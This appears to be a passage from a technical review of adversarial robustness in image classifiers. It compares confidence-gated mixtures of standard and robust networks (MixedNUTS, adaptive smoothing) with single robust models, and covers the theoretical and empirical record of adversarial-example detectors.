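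AUROC is only indirect evidence about a gate. It normally compares right and wrong answers on images that are either all clean or all attacked, but the gate depends on h being more confident in its right answers under attack than in its mistakes on clean images.

### What attacks do to the ranking

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in adversarially trained networks. They trained WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with six existing methods and one of their own, using four ways of varying the training images and three random seeds. On clean images, the AUROC ranged from about 0.77 to 0.87, and from about 0.73 to 0.83 for similar networks on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, the CIFAR-10 range rose to about 0.90 to 0.97.

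A network's confidence probably seems more informative under attack only because of how AutoAttack works. AutoAttack stops once it has flipped a label, so many wrong answers are only just over the decision boundary and have low confidence. When it fails, it normally leaves the image unaltered, so right answers keep the confidence they had on the clean image.

Another measure from the same experiments supports this. AUGRC describes a system that accepts its most confident answers first and gradually accepts the rest, and it averages the share of all images that are both accepted and wrong. Lower is better. It depends only on the error rate e and the ranking:

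AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC).

For ordinary adversarial training with Cutout, which blanks out patches of the training images, the AUGRC was 12.20% under AutoAttack and 15.54% under 100 steps of PGD. PGD is the weaker attack and should cause fewer errors, so its higher AUGRC must come from worse ranking. By the formula, the AUROC was at most about 0.84 under PGD, compared with 0.97 under AutoAttack and 0.86 on clean images. Attacks therefore seem to make the robust network's ranking somewhat worse but leave it well above chance.

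Sournac and colleagues also found that better robust accuracy often comes with worse ranking. With Cutout, the 2024 method IKL-AT had a robust accuracy of 55.85%, compared with 52.07% for ordinary adversarial training, but its AUROC on clean images was only 0.77, compared with 0.86. This is a reason to doubt the advice to use the most robust model available as h, because a more robust network may lose part of its advantage if its mistakes on clean images are harder to tell from its right answers.

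Sournac and colleagues' own method, evidential adversarial training, tries to improve both. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and training penalises changes in that evidence under attack. With basic augmentation, it reached 88.16% accuracy on clean images and 55.38% under AutoAttack, with a clean AUROC of 0.86. They designed it for systems that decline to answer when unsure, but it would probably also work well as the robust classifier h.

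Standard networks do much worse under attack. On clean images, the 14 standard CIFAR-10 networks in Kalita and Singh's study had an average AUROC of 0.920 for separating right answers from wrong ones, higher than any of the robust networks above. When Kalita and Singh attacked four of the standard networks with 20 steps of PGD, the AUROC on the attacked images fell to 0.10 at ε = 4/255 and 0.06 at 8/255. The attacks changed at least 98% of the predictions, so these figures are based on very few right answers, but the AUROC clearly fell.

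A second test measured how well confidence separated clean images from attacked ones across all 14 networks. Here, an AUROC below 0.5 means that attacked images tend to have higher confidence. The AUROC was 0.370 at 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At 8/255, the largest limit, a random attacked image had higher confidence than a random clean one about 98% of the time.

Despite this consistent reversal, a gate could not reliably detect attacks by looking for extreme confidence in g. The confidence was extreme because the attacks in this test pushed the error as high as they could. An attacker who knew about such a gate could stop as soon as g's label changed, while g's confidence was still ordinary.

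### Unfamiliar images and attacks

All of these margins were measured on images like those in the training data, or on attacks of the kind that h was trained to resist. In practice, photographs may also be blurred, noisy or badly lit even when nobody has attacked them.

The robust network's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones almost as well on corrupted images as on clean ones. Sournac and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity. For ordinary adversarial training with basic augmentation, accuracy fell from 85.11% to 76.10%, but the AUROC only fell from 0.87 to 0.85. The AUROC for the other methods also usually fell by 0.02 or less.

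The standard network may be the bigger problem. Kalita and Singh's 14 standard networks had an average AUROC of 0.835 on 19 types of corruption from the same collection, down from 0.920 on clean images. On the four types of noise, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so their average accuracy on noisy images was at most 62%. The robust networks of Sournac and colleagues averaged about 76% over all corruptions. The two figures cover different sets of corruptions, but they suggest that h may be more accurate than g on noisy images even without an attack.

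That would undermine the reason for giving uncertain images to g. The second term in the account of gains and losses would grow, and the switch could do worse than h alone on noisy images. The damage should be limited, because g only takes over when the class gap is small and h's confidence remains informative. A designer who expects noisy images should still measure both terms on them before choosing t.

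Kalita and Singh also tried supplementing confidence with a consistency check, which makes six mild changes to an image, such as a slight blur or rotation, and records whether the label or the confidence changes. The check detected mistakes on noisy images better than the margin did. However, a rule that combined the check with confidence gained almost nothing on noisy images when it was trained without any, so a gate that learns to recognise one kind of unusual image may not help much with another.

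An attack that h was not trained to resist may push h's margins below t or flip its answers. The main evidence on such attacks is encouraging but indirect. Bai and colleagues report that their mixed classifier was tested by the OODRobustBench team, which built a benchmark for robustness under changed conditions. The tests used kinds of attack not seen in training. The mixed classifier had both higher clean accuracy and higher robustness than its own robust network, and was the most robust of the many models compared.

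This result is surprising because a mixture can beat h on attacked images only if g helps, and g has almost no resistance to attack. The attacks may have been aimed mostly at h. In an experiment with the two ResNet-18 networks, Bai and colleagues used PGD to attack mixtures with different mixing weights, then gave the altered images to each network separately. g was more accurate than h when α was above 0.9967, where the attack concentrated almost entirely on h, and less accurate when α was lower. If something similar happened in the benchmark, an attack aimed more at g might remove the mixture's advantage over h.

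## Setting the threshold and reshaping the confidence

The robust network h's margins on clean inputs it gets wrong overlap with its margins on attacked inputs it gets right, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To get a better trade-off from the same two networks, a designer has to change the margins.

In MixedNUTS, Bai and colleagues do this by applying a formula to h's scores before the softmax. They choose the formula's three parameters and the mixing weight α together in a short search, without retraining either network.

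The formula is only useful if it changes the order of the margins. If it stretched or shrank them all without reordering them, the designer could get the same result by moving the threshold. It has to give more of h's mistakes on clean inputs smaller margins than the correct answers the system needs to protect.

### Reshaping the scores

In MixedNUTS, g's output is one-hot, so only its label matters. For each image, h's scores go through four steps:

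1. The system standardises the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On ImageNet, it calculates the mean and variance from the 250 highest-scoring classes, because the other 750 add noise and hardly affect the prediction.
2. It adds c, a negative number, and applies a clamping function called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero.
3. It raises the size of each result to the power p and keeps the sign. Since p is above 1, numbers smaller than 1 shrink and larger ones grow.
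4. It multiplies everything by s.

In symbols, if z_i is the standardised score of class i, the new score is

s · sign(u_i) · |u_i|^p, where u_i = GELU(z_i + c).

The softmax then turns the new scores into probabilities as usual.

For the CIFAR-100 pair, the search chose s = 0.612, p = 3.57 and c = −2.14. With these values, any class with a standardised score below 2 gets a new score of almost exactly zero. The effect on the margin depends on the two highest scores. Here are three made-up images, assuming that the other 98 scores have a roughly bell-shaped spread:

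| Two highest standardised scores | Margin before reshaping | Margin after reshaping |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 and 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 4.0 and 3.9 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 3.0 and 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

In the first image, one class scores clearly highest, and the margin rises to almost 1. In the third, no class scores far above the rest, and the margin falls to nearly 0. The second image is an exception to Bai and colleagues' description of the formula as lowering h's confidence when classes compete. Its top two classes are almost tied, but both score so highly that the power step turns a small lead into a large one.

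The second and third images have also swapped places. The new margin seems to depend less on how close the runner-up is and more on how far the top class is above the other classes overall.

The threshold for this pair is about 0.014. For the third image, h's reshaped probabilities are close to 0.01 for all 100 classes, so g would decide the image whatever label it gave. Without reshaping, a mixture could keep h's answer when g's label was implausible, such as truck for a photograph where h gave most of the probability to cat and dog. With these parameters, it can't do that when h has low confidence.

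### Choosing the parameters

The designer wants the highest clean accuracy that still meets a chosen level of robust accuracy. Testing this directly would mean attacking the whole system once for every combination of parameters. An attack on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images took Bai and colleagues 3,752 seconds on one graphics card, and their search covers 512 combinations, so attacking the system for each one would take at least 22 days.

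They therefore solve an easier problem that involves only h. Let m(x) be h's margin on image x after reshaping, and m*(x) the minimum margin that an attacker can force. The search chooses s, p, c and α to

minimise P( m(x) ≥ t ) over the clean images that h gets wrong,

subject to P( m*(x) ≥ t ) ≥ β over the images that h gets right under attack,

where t = (1 − α)/α and α is between 1/2 and 1.

The first line is the share of h's mistakes that g has no chance to correct. The second line requires the margin lemma to protect at least a fraction β of h's robust answers. Bai and colleagues set β to 98.5% for the two CIFAR datasets and 99% for ImageNet.

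The search has four steps:

1. Run h on 1,000 images and save its standardised scores for the ones it gets wrong.
2. Attack h once on the same images, looking for the smallest margin, and save the scores for the altered images that it still gets right.
3. For each combination of s, p and c, reshape both sets of saved scores and calculate the margins. Set t to the margin that 98.5% of the right answers under attack reach or exceed, then count the clean mistakes that are also at or above t.
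4. Keep the combination that leaves the fewest mistakes above t, and set α = 1/(1 + t).

Step 3 always sets t as high as the robustness target allows, because a lower t would leave more mistakes uncorrected. This determines α, so the search only covers the other three parameters. Trying eight values of each takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. A designer who later wants a different balance can change β and repeat the last two steps without running another attack.

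On CIFAR-100, a threshold of 0.014 gives α = 0.986, so g gets only 1.4% of the weight in the average. It can still overrule h on about half of h's clean mistakes, because the reshaping has pushed their margins below 0.014.

The simplification assumes that g is right on every clean image that h gets right, which is a less safe assumption on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. It also assumes that reshaping never changes h's label. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so it can reverse the order of two low scores, but this is nearly harmless in practice. Reshaping lowered h's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.27% to 93.25%, a difference of two images, and did not change it on the other two datasets.

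The third assumption is that h's margin on a mistake is unrelated to whether g is right. This is the least plausible assumption, because some images are hard for any network. If g also tends to fail on the images where h is least confident, lowering h's margins there helps less than the search predicts. On CIFAR-100, however, the predicted gain of 808 images was close to the actual 786, so the assumption seems to cause little error for that pair. As a simple remedy, Bai and colleagues suggest that step 3 count only h's mistakes on images that g classifies correctly. The search would then depend on g, whereas in its current form an engineer can replace g with a better network without searching again.

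### Gains and losses on the three datasets

The table compares MixedNUTS with its own robust network. The attacks use ε = 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The attack on the mixture is a version of AutoAttack that Bai and colleagues adapted to the mixture's gate.

| Dataset | h, clean | MixedNUTS, clean | h, under AutoAttack | MixedNUTS, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% | 95.19% | 71.07% | 69.71% |
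| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 83.08% | 42.67% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% | 81.48% | 59.56% | 58.50% |

The mixture recovers 49% of the gap in clean accuracy between h and g on CIFAR-100, 37% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet. Even on CIFAR-100, it falls well short of a perfect gate.

The trade-off also varies by dataset. For each percentage point of robust accuracy it gives up, MixedNUTS gains 9.0 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, 2.4 on ImageNet and 1.4 on CIFAR-10. Bai and colleagues instead compare relative changes in the number of errors, and report that the relative fall in clean errors is 6 to 21 times the relative rise in errors under attack. This measure makes the CIFAR-10 result look better because h makes few clean errors there, so removing 192 of them is a 29% reduction. Their ImageNet figures give a ratio of 4.6 by the same measure, which is below their stated range.

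Whether it is worth gaining 1.4 points of accuracy on clean images for each point lost on attacked ones depends on how often the system is attacked. If the share of attacked images is q, the mixture classifies more CIFAR-10 images correctly than h when 1.92 · (1 − q) > 1.36 · q, that is, when q is below 59%. Most image classifiers probably face far fewer attacks than that. But a mistake under attack can do much more harm than an ordinary one, since the attacker chose the image for a reason.

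Setting up the method takes little computation. The single attack takes about an hour for CIFAR-100 and just under three hours for ImageNet on one graphics card. Running the method is more demanding because every image has to go through both networks. It takes 25% more computation than h alone on CIFAR-10, where h is unusually large for its accuracy, but 101% more on ImageNet, where the two networks are about the same size.

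### Where the improvement comes from

Most of the benefit on CIFAR-100 comes from the reshaping. On a sample of 1,000 images, Bai and colleagues compared the full method with simpler versions:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture without reshaping | 77.6% | 39.9% |
| Mixture with GELU only | 77.9% | 40.4% |
| MixedNUTS | 82.8% | 41.6% |

The robust network alone scores about 75% clean accuracy and 43% robust accuracy. Plain mixing gains perhaps two or three points of clean accuracy and loses about three points of robust accuracy, which is a poor result for a method that requires a second network. With reshaping, the same pair of networks gains more than seven points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy.

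Most of the benefit seems to come from the power step rather than the clamping function. When Bai and colleagues removed the clamp and repeated the search, 50.4% of h's clean mistakes stayed above the threshold, compared with 50.0% with GELU. The search compensated for the missing clamp by returning a power of 10.5 instead of 3.57. Such a high power can produce numbers too large or too small to compute accurately, so GELU mainly keeps the arithmetic stable.

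Making g one-hot also had little effect on accuracy. With clean accuracy held at 82.8%, accuracy under attack was 41.6% with one-hot outputs and 41.3% with g's ordinary probabilities, a difference of three images in 1,000, which is too small to show much. The better reason for the one-hot step is that it turns the mixture into a simple threshold rule, which makes the quick search possible.

The parameters seem to transfer between similar networks. For three robust CIFAR-10 networks from three different papers, the search gave the same s and c, and the same p for two of the three. Bai and colleagues suggest that an engineer who cannot compute h's gradients could reuse the values found for another network. However, this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shared values, s = 5, c = −1.1 and p = 4, are all at the edge of the range searched on CIFAR-10. The best values for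 these networks may lie outside that range and differ from each other. If so, the loss of accuracy is probably small, because many combinations give similar results.

### Comparison with training one network for balance

The balance between clean and robust accuracy is usually set during training. TRADES, a widely used training method from 2019, penalises a network both for predicting wrong labels and for changes in its output under attack. A weight sets the importance of the second penalty, and each new balance requires training another network.

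Bai and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 6. They mixed the network with weight 0 (as g) and the one with weight 6 (as h), varying β from 1 to 0. On 1,000 test images, the mixtures had a much better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than the TRADES networks with intermediate weights, and MixedNUTS did better than plain mixing.

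A mixture contains two networks, so its advantage might come from size alone. Bai and colleagues tested this by training a larger TRADES network that matched the pair in parameters and computation per image. It did no better than the original, but they left the other training settings unchanged and acknowledge that these were probably wrong for the larger network. The experiment therefore shows that mixing is an easier way to use the extra computation, but not that a well-trained single network of the same size would be worse.

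### How much the shortcuts cost

MixedNUTS falls slightly short of its robustness target on all three datasets. It keeps 98.1% of h's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on CIFAR-100, where the target for both is 98.5%. On ImageNet, it keeps 98.2%, and the target is 99%. It lost 136 of h's robust answers on CIFAR-10, but needed to lose at most 107 to meet the target. On ImageNet, for which the code published by Bai and colleagues uses 5,000 test images, it lost 53 and needed to lose at most 30.

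If the search had used the true minimum margins of all the test images, the margin lemma would have ruled this out. The error must therefore come from the sample of 1,000 images, the estimated margins, or both.

On CIFAR-100, the threshold depends on only the six or seven smallest margins in the sample, because h withstands the attack on about 430 of the 1,000 images, and 1.5% of 430 is about six. When Bai and colleagues used only 100 images, the equivalent number was less than one, and the search set the threshold too high. Clean accuracy rose to 85.1%, but accuracy under attack fell to 39.5%. With 300 images, the results were almost the same as with 1,000.

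If the search used an unlucky sample of images, accuracy should suffer more on images outside the sample than on those within it. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 41.60% on the 1,000 images used in the search and 41.82% on the rest. On CIFAR-10, it was 69.20% and 69.77%. An unlucky sample is therefore unlikely to explain the shortfall on these two datasets. On ImageNet, the system did 2.87 points worse on the images outside the sample, so the choice of sample may have mattered more there.

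The estimated margins are the more likely cause. The search attacks h before reshaping, on the assumption that the same altered images also give the smallest margins afterwards. But reshaping can swap the order of two images, as in the example above, or of two altered versions of one image. An attacker who knows the formula can look for the version with the smallest reshaped margin.

When Bai and colleagues attacked the reshaped CIFAR-100 network instead and lowered t to match, the share of mistakes on clean inputs that fell above t rose from 50.0% to 66.7%. If g corrects the third still below t at the same rate as before, clean accuracy would be about 80.6% instead of 83.08%. By this estimate, about 2.5 of the 7.9 points gained depend on a threshold that is too high for the stated target.

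They conclude that the search still works, since it reduces the share of mistakes left above t even by the stricter measure. That seems fair for the system as a whole, which lost only 23 more robust answers than intended on CIFAR-100. The attacker has to make g wrong and keep h's margin low in the same altered image, so many of the newly exposed answers probably stayed correct. But the test covers only the values of s, p and c that the search had already chosen, and others might do better against the stronger attack. A designer could look for them by attacking the reshaped network, searching again and repeating until the threshold stops changing. Each round would take about an hour.

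### Better robust networks

Mixed classifiers still have the highest clean accuracy on the public leaderboards for robust models. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any known test has found. In April 2026, MixedNUTS was third on this list, and the robust network it uses was first. Two earlier mixtures by Bai and colleagues, which have a trained gate, were sixth and eighth, with clean accuracies of 85.21% and 80.18%. No single network on the list had a clean accuracy above 75.22%.

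On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS ranked sixth and a mixture with a trained gate ranked eighth. Their clean accuracies, 95.19% and 95.23%, were the highest on the list and slightly above the 94.78% of an undefended network included for reference. The top entry, a single WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), reached 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. MixedNUTS has 1.51 points more clean accuracy than that network but 4.00 points less robust accuracy. This is a much worse trade-off than in the comparison with its own robust network, where MixedNUTS was already only a modest improvement on CIFAR-10.

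The results in *VanillaBench* support the same conclusion for ImageNet. The best standard model scores 91.00% on clean images, and the best of 30 robust models scores 9.52 points lower, or 81.48%. That matches the clean accuracy of MixedNUTS, although *VanillaBench* names a different model when it discusses the smallest gaps. The most robust model in the study, MeanSparse, scores 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under AutoAttack.

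The figure for MeanSparse under attack is probably too high. MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained robust network, and this operation can interfere with the gradients that AutoAttack uses. When testers worked around it on the CIFAR datasets, the robust accuracy of three MeanSparse models fell by 2.2 to 3.1 points. A similar fall on ImageNet would put the model's robust accuracy at about 59% or 60%, only slightly above the 58.50% of MixedNUTS.

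These leaderboards are also out of date. According to *VanillaBench*, the newest model on RobustBench in July 2026 was from 2024. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported better single networks that were not on the April 2026 lists. They used a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. Earlier transformers had been less robust than WideResNets on small datasets, which Wu and colleagues attributed to overfitting. They trained theirs with TRADES on the original images and 50 million synthetic ones.

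| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| Wu and colleagues' largest transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% | 82.45% | 44.07% |

On CIFAR-10, the transformer has higher clean accuracy than MixedNUTS and is more robust. On CIFAR-100, it nearly matches MixedNUTS's clean accuracy and is 2.27 points more robust. It has 302 million parameters, while MixedNUTS has 499.5 million. An engineer who could use this transformer would have little reason to choose the published version of MixedNUTS for either dataset.

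The transformer could also serve as the robust classifier in a new mixture, but there would be less clean accuracy to gain. With the same standard networks as before, the gap in clean accuracy between g and h would shrink from 5.23 points to 2.74 on CIFAR-10, and from 16.16 to 8.93 on CIFAR-100. If MixedNUTS recovered the same share of the gap and lost the same share of robust accuracy, it would gain about 1.0 point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lose 1.4 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it would gain about 4.3 points and lose 0.9, so mixing would still be worthwhile there.

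These estimates assume that the transformer's margins separate right answers from mistakes as well as the older networks' margins do. This may not hold, because Wu and colleagues trained the transformer with heavy label smoothing, which discourages a network from putting all its probability on the correct class. That changes the confidence the gate relies on. Standardising the scores would correct for a general drop in confidence, but not for a change in which images have the larger margins.

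A better standard network would widen the gap again. The best standard models in *VanillaBench* reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 96.08% on CIFAR-100, compared with 98.50% and 91.38% for those in MixedNUTS. With the strongest network of each kind, the gap would be 13.63 points on CIFAR-100, not far below the original 16.16, but only 3.74 on CIFAR-10.

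## Gates that are trained to choose

A trained gate sets the mixing weight separately for each image, whereas MixedNUTS applies one weight to every image. The most thoroughly tested example is adaptive smoothing, which Bai and colleagues published in 2023, a year before MixedNUTS. Like MixedNUTS, it averages the probabilities of a standard network g and a robust network h, but a third network outputs the weight α.

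### Why one mixing weight does not suit every image

The best weight depends on which network the attacker targets. An image altered to fool g should go to h, but one altered to fool only h should go to g, because a change that fools h often leaves g's label correct. Bai and colleagues found that increasing α raised a mixture's accuracy when PGD targeted g alone and lowered it when PGD targeted h alone.

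Attacks that fool only h are probably uncommon, though. In the experiment on attacked mixtures, g did better than h only when α was above 0.9967. At that value g contributes just 0.33% of the average, yet PGD still hurt g as much as it hurt h. An attacker who gives g any weight will therefore usually fool it. The images that should go to g come mainly from attackers who don't know g exists, such as those who transfer an attack from a public robust network.

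### The ideal gate

Bai and colleagues proved that some gate could handle all of these cases. For any clean or altered image x′, let

α(x′) = 0 if g labels x′ correctly, and α(x′) = 1 if it does not.

The system then outputs g's label whenever g is right and h's label otherwise, so it is right whenever either network is. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as g's, and its robust accuracy is at least as high as h's. It could be more robust than h, since an attacker would have to fool both networks with the same altered image.

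The proof assumes that no altered image is within ε of images from two different classes. Otherwise an altered image could have two correct labels. This seems reasonable for photographs at the usual values of ε.

However, the theorem proves only that such a gate exists. It doesn't show how to compute α from the image, and the definition of α uses the correct label, which is what the system is trying to find. With two classes, at least, building the ideal gate is no easier than classifying every image correctly, because anyone who knew whether g was right could keep its label or swap it for the other one, and would never need h.

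### How adaptive smoothing's gate works

The gate is a modified ResNet-18 that takes features from both g and h as input. Features are the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way from the image to the label. The gate takes one set from the first layer of each network and another from about halfway through. Bai and colleagues used two depths because an attacker can sometimes alter an image so that its features at one depth resemble those of a different image. The gate outputs a number between 0 and 1 without using randomness, which would make the system harder to test.

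Training changes only the gate, not g or h. The training images include both clean and attacked ones. Bai and colleagues varied the size of the attacks and the number of steps, and they often added a term to the attacker's objective that pushed α down. This term exposed the gate to attacks meant to shift weight to g.

The training minimises a combination of two errors:

L = a · L_mix + b · L_gate + c · L_mix · L_gate.

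L_mix is the cross-entropy error of the whole system's output. L_gate measures how far α is from its target, which is 0 or 1 depending on whether the image is clean and, if not, on the kind of attack.

L_mix alone does not train the gate well because h classifies attacked images from its own training set much more accurately than new ones (93.01% against 45.55% for the robust ResNet-18). Attacks therefore fool h on few of the gate's training images, so L_mix does little to train the gate to switch to g. L_gate avoids this problem but weights every image equally, even though a bad choice of α does no harm when both networks are right. The product term increases the penalty for the gate's errors on images that the whole system gets wrong.

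Bai and colleagues compared 12 settings of a, b and c on CIFAR-10, adjusting each gate so that the system's clean accuracy was 90%. The best setting, a = 0, b = 1.5 and c = 0.2, reached 55.1% under a 20-step PGD attack on the whole system. Because a was 0, L_mix affected training only through the product term. Rescaling the gate's output later raised the best result to 55.7%. A constant α gave 52.6% at the same clean accuracy, so the trained gate added about three points, but only against the kind of attack used to train it.

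### Changing the attack

The robustness of the system depends heavily on which attacks the gate met in training. Bai and colleagues tested it with four:

- Grey-box PGD has no access to the gate's gradients.
- White-box PGD uses the gradient of the whole system, including the gate.
- White-box AutoAttack has the same access.
- Adaptive AutoAttack also includes a search that tries to lower α.

They trained a separate gate on each of the first three. To save time, the AutoAttack gate trained only on the two APGD attacks, but the tests also included FAB and Square Attack. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

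| Gate trained on | Clean | Grey-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-box PGD | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| White-box PGD | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

The robust network in this experiment, which is older than the one in MixedNUTS, scores 69.17% on clean images, 40.86% under PGD and 36.98% under AutoAttack. The gate trained on grey-box PGD adds nearly 15 points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point under that attack. But giving the attacker the gate's gradient lowers accuracy by 9.45 points, and AutoAttack reduces it to 23.54%, well below what h achieves alone.

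Training the gate on AutoAttack helps a lot. The system keeps 32.94%, which is 4.04 points below h, and gains 11.73 points of clean accuracy. It loses only 0.34 points when PGD has access to the gate. Its clean accuracy is about three points lower than with the other two gates, presumably because a gate that has to recognise more kinds of attack sends more clean images to h.

The results on CIFAR-10 are less favourable:

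| Gate trained on | Clean | Grey-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-box PGD | 92.05% | 57.22% | 56.63% | 40.04% | 39.85% |
| White-box PGD | 92.07% | 57.25% | 57.09% | 40.02% | 39.70% |
| AutoAttack | 91.51% | 56.30% | 56.29% | 42.78% | 42.66% |

Here h scores 84.92% on clean images and 53.09% under AutoAttack. Even the best gate loses 10.31 points under AutoAttack to gain 6.59 on clean images. A system with this gate classifies more images correctly than h only if fewer than 39% of all images are attacked.

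White-box PGD hardly affects any of the CIFAR-10 gates. All three systems appear about as robust as h under PGD, but AutoAttack removes another 13 to 17 points, so testing with PGD alone would have missed the problem.

The adaptive version of AutoAttack adds surprisingly little. One CIFAR-100 gate classified 23.78% of images correctly under the adaptive version, slightly more than the 23.54% under ordinary AutoAttack. If the new search ran in addition to the standard ones, accuracy should not have been higher, because an extra attack can only find more mistakes. The new search may have replaced one of the standard ones, or random variation between runs may have hidden a small effect. Either way, the last column is weak evidence that the gate can withstand an attack designed around it.

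### The best trained gates

For their strongest systems, Bai and colleagues used better networks and restricted the gate's output, α, to a narrow range after training. During training, α could take any value from 0 to 1 so that the attacks would exploit the gate fully. In use, α stayed between 0.96 and 1 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it stayed between 0.84 and 0.99 for one system and between 0.815 and 0.915 for the other.

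By the margin lemma, if these limits hold α at 0.84 or above, the system keeps h's answer wherever h leads every other class by at least 0.19, even if the attacker controls the gate completely. Some of the protection therefore doesn't depend on the gate recognising the attack.

| System | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
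| h in adaptive smoothing | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 83.08% | 41.80% |

When Bai and colleagues submitted the CIFAR-100 system to RobustBench, its clean accuracy was about ten points higher than any other listed model's, and only its own robust network had higher robust accuracy. AutoAttack gave no warning about the results. It gives one when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by at least 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because such a drop suggests the gradients were misleading.

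Yet MixedNUTS loses less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gains, without training a gate. On CIFAR-100, where the two systems use the same pair of networks, adaptive smoothing gains 2.5 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it loses, compared with 9.0 for MixedNUTS. This is partly because MixedNUTS is tuned for a smaller gain, and the first few points probably require the least loss of robust accuracy. But even the MixedNUTS system tuned on only 100 images, with 85.1% clean accuracy and 39.5% under attack, was slightly more robust than adaptive smoothing at about the same clean accuracy. So far, a gate trained on attacked images seems to do no better than a formula with four tuned numbers.

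### The record of attack detectors

Adaptive smoothing's gate is based on an attack detector, a network that labels an image as clean or altered. Such detectors have long had a poor record against unfamiliar attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all of them. Three used a second neural network, and the others tested for statistical differences between clean and altered images or checked how the classifier responded to blurring or random changes.

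Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The first did not know about the detector, the second knew its design and how its developers had trained it, and the third knew everything about it, including its parameters. Six of the ten detection methods were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against the first attacker. Against the third, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

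One of their attacks shows how little a separate detector can add. The defence had a classifier for handwritten digits and a second network that caught 98% of attacks from someone unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner merged the two into a single imaginary classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". They gave this class the score

(D + 1) · (the classifier's highest score),

where D is the detector's output and is positive when it flags the image. The extra class has the highest score whenever the detector flags an image. So if the merged classifier assigns an ordinary wrong label, the image has fooled the classifier and passed the detector as well. An ordinary attack on the merged classifier succeeded every time. The average change to the image, measured as a Euclidean distance, rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

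They also found that the formula for combining the two networks was critical, because an obvious choice could make a weak defence look strong. This is another reason to be cautious about the adaptive version of AutoAttack, which tested only one way of including the gate.

Bai and colleagues adapted one of the ten detectors, and they acknowledge that a joint attack on that detector and its classifier had reduced its detection rate to nearly zero. They gave their gate features from two networks instead of one and trained it on stronger attacks, including some aimed at the gate itself. The AutoAttack results suggest that these changes helped, but the two PGD-trained gates show that they did not make the gate robust to attacks in general.

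A gate has one advantage over a detector. An attacker who gets past a detector faces no other defense, but if the attacker fools a gate with a high minimum α, the robust classifier h still has most of the weight in the mixture.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gave a theoretical reason for the poor record of detectors. It defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. A detector is robust at a clean image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. Rejecting x itself counts as a mistake, since otherwise a detector could succeed by rejecting everything.

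His theorem turns a detector that is robust within ε into a classifier that is robust within ε/2. Neither its clean error nor its error under attack is higher than the detector's. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the image, and if it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within a distance of ε/2 for another image that it doesn't reject, and output the label of that one.
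3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. If the detector rejects the altered image, the search will succeed, because x is within range and a robust detector does not reject x. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 from the altered one and therefore at most ε from x. Since the detector is robust within ε and accepts this image, the label it gives the image must be correct.

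Conversely, a classifier that is robust within ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust within ε. The detector rejects any image that has a neighbour within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. This also rejects clean images near a boundary between classes, so the detector's clean accuracy can be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

Neither construction is practical, because searching every image within a given distance is intractable for a neural network. An efficient detector might therefore exist even if nobody can build an equally efficient classifier. Tramèr argues that a strong detector should still be surprising, because the construction needs no additional training data, and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does. This argument is based on experience and is not part of the proof.

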